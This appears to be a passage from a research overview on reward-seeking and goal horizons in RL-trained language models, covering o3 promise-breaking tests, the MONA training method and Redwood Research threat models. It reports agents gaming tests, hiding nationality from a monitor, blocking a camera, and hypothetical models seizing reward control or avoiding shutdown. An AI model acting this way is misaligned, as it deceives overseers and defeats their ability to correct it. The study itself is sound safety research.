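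They also instilled beliefs about honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Learning to cheat may strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points before training that taught the model to cheat and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

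In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, but it does not refute the o3 result, because the two experiments used different models and training runs.

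None of these results measures a model's horizon. A model gives the same answer whether it breaks its promise because it wants a high score on this task or because it wants a high score so that training won't change its long-term goals. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Their method could be adapted to separate the two kinds of reward-seeker in the LessWrong analysis by making a model believe that a certain choice lowers its score on this episode but raises its scores on later ones.

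Two related works examine why some traits become more common in training. One of them, *Physics of RL*, presents a mathematical model in which an AI either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific skills in each attempt at a task. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and practice improves it further. In a single environment, task-specific skills may catch up before reasoning about reward has spread. If there are many environments and reasoning about reward transfers between them better than specific skills do, it can become the more common approach even if it was very rare at first. Because the model counts an attempt as reward-seeking whether reward is the final aim or a means to something later, it also leaves open whether an AI trained on many kinds of short task would end up with short-term or long-term goals.

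Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against several training processes, and they hope such measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Anyone applying the framework to goal span would first need a way to tell short-span from long-span goals in a model's behaviour.

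### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), shortens the training span to a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest return. With MONA, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

r₀ + A₀,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A₀ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to.

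In the workshop, selling earns 3 now and upgrading earns nothing. Without approval, an agent trained on single steps would always sell. If the overseer understands that better machines will pay for themselves and gives upgrading an approval of 4, the agent learns to upgrade. Approval works like the terminal value in a short planning window, but it comes from the overseer's foresight rather than from rewards the agent has collected. If upgrading paid off only because it let the workshop falsify its accounts later, those later profits would not reinforce upgrading.

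MONA targets reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | Multi-step hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that bad code passes | High measured score, poor code | Lower measured score, better code |
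| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the tone of the rewrite | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions do not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in front of a camera | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

The first two tasks used a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and had only two steps. In the programming task, a rater scored the agent's tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent benefited from writing easy tests because they raised the reward for the code at the next step. MONA left out that later reward, so the agent gained nothing by making its tests easy.

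In the loan task, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while their finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The agent with ordinary training avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed about the same, close to the best possible without using nationality.

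The hack returned in another version of the loan task, where approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks good to the overseer in advance, not on how it turns out.

Because of this restriction, an agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to expert players. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that simply lists the expected answers. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using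 MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor by other means.

MONA removes a training incentive, but it does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still carry out a multi-step hack if it has acquired a tendency to do so from elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests that MONA favours return-on-the-action seekers, which care only about their present action, though it could also produce a mix of other motives. Such a model could hardly take over the world in one step. It might still cooperate with itself across separate actions, because if one action gained control of the rewards, the model could then easily reward the others. Redwood Research is not much reassured by arguments that such cooperation would be difficult.

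### When episodes get longer

With longer episodes, training directly rewards a model for considering later consequences. Farquhar and colleagues give a small demonstration in the camera task by varying how many steps of later reward the agent learned from. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes is worth the extra steps. An agent that learned from one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one box. When it learned from enough steps ahead, it blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to learn from more steps to do the task at all, but with some intermediate numbers of steps it still performed well without blocking the camera.

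Training each action on rewards over an intermediate span creates a horizon that moves forward with each step, so rewards beyond the span can still influence the action indirectly. If each action learns from rewards up to two steps ahead, the first action's result depends on how the agent behaves at the next step, which depends on rewards at the step after that. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than that of ordinary long-span training, but find its effects hard to predict.

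A longer episode gives a model that wants reward only on the current episode more time to gain control over how that reward is decided. Redwood Research compares a model rewarded after building a single training environment with one that treats its whole deployment as an episode. The first model would have to disempower people before its reward arrived, which is unlikely to be possible. Disempowering people could be a workable way for the second model to get a high reward. The second model would also have a stronger motive to avoid shutdown, because more reward would be at stake. An on-episode reward-seeker with episodes that long could be nearly as dangerous as a beyond-episode one.

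Longer episodes could also remove one of the pressures against broader goals. If ten instances are each rewarded for their own part of a project, training penalises an instance that neglects its part to help the others. If all ten share one reward for the finished project, training reinforces helping the others, and a model that cares about every instance is not penalised for it.

How far ahead a model's goals extend after deployment depends on how long it believes its episode to be. A model trained on one-hour tasks might spend months managing a company's software without receiving any reward. It could treat each request as a separate episode, treat the whole job as one, or act as if it were still in training and imagine how a grader would score it. Redwood Research considers this ambiguous, but thinks developers may reduce the ambiguity by continuing to train models while they work. The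 length of the episodes in that later training would then matter too.
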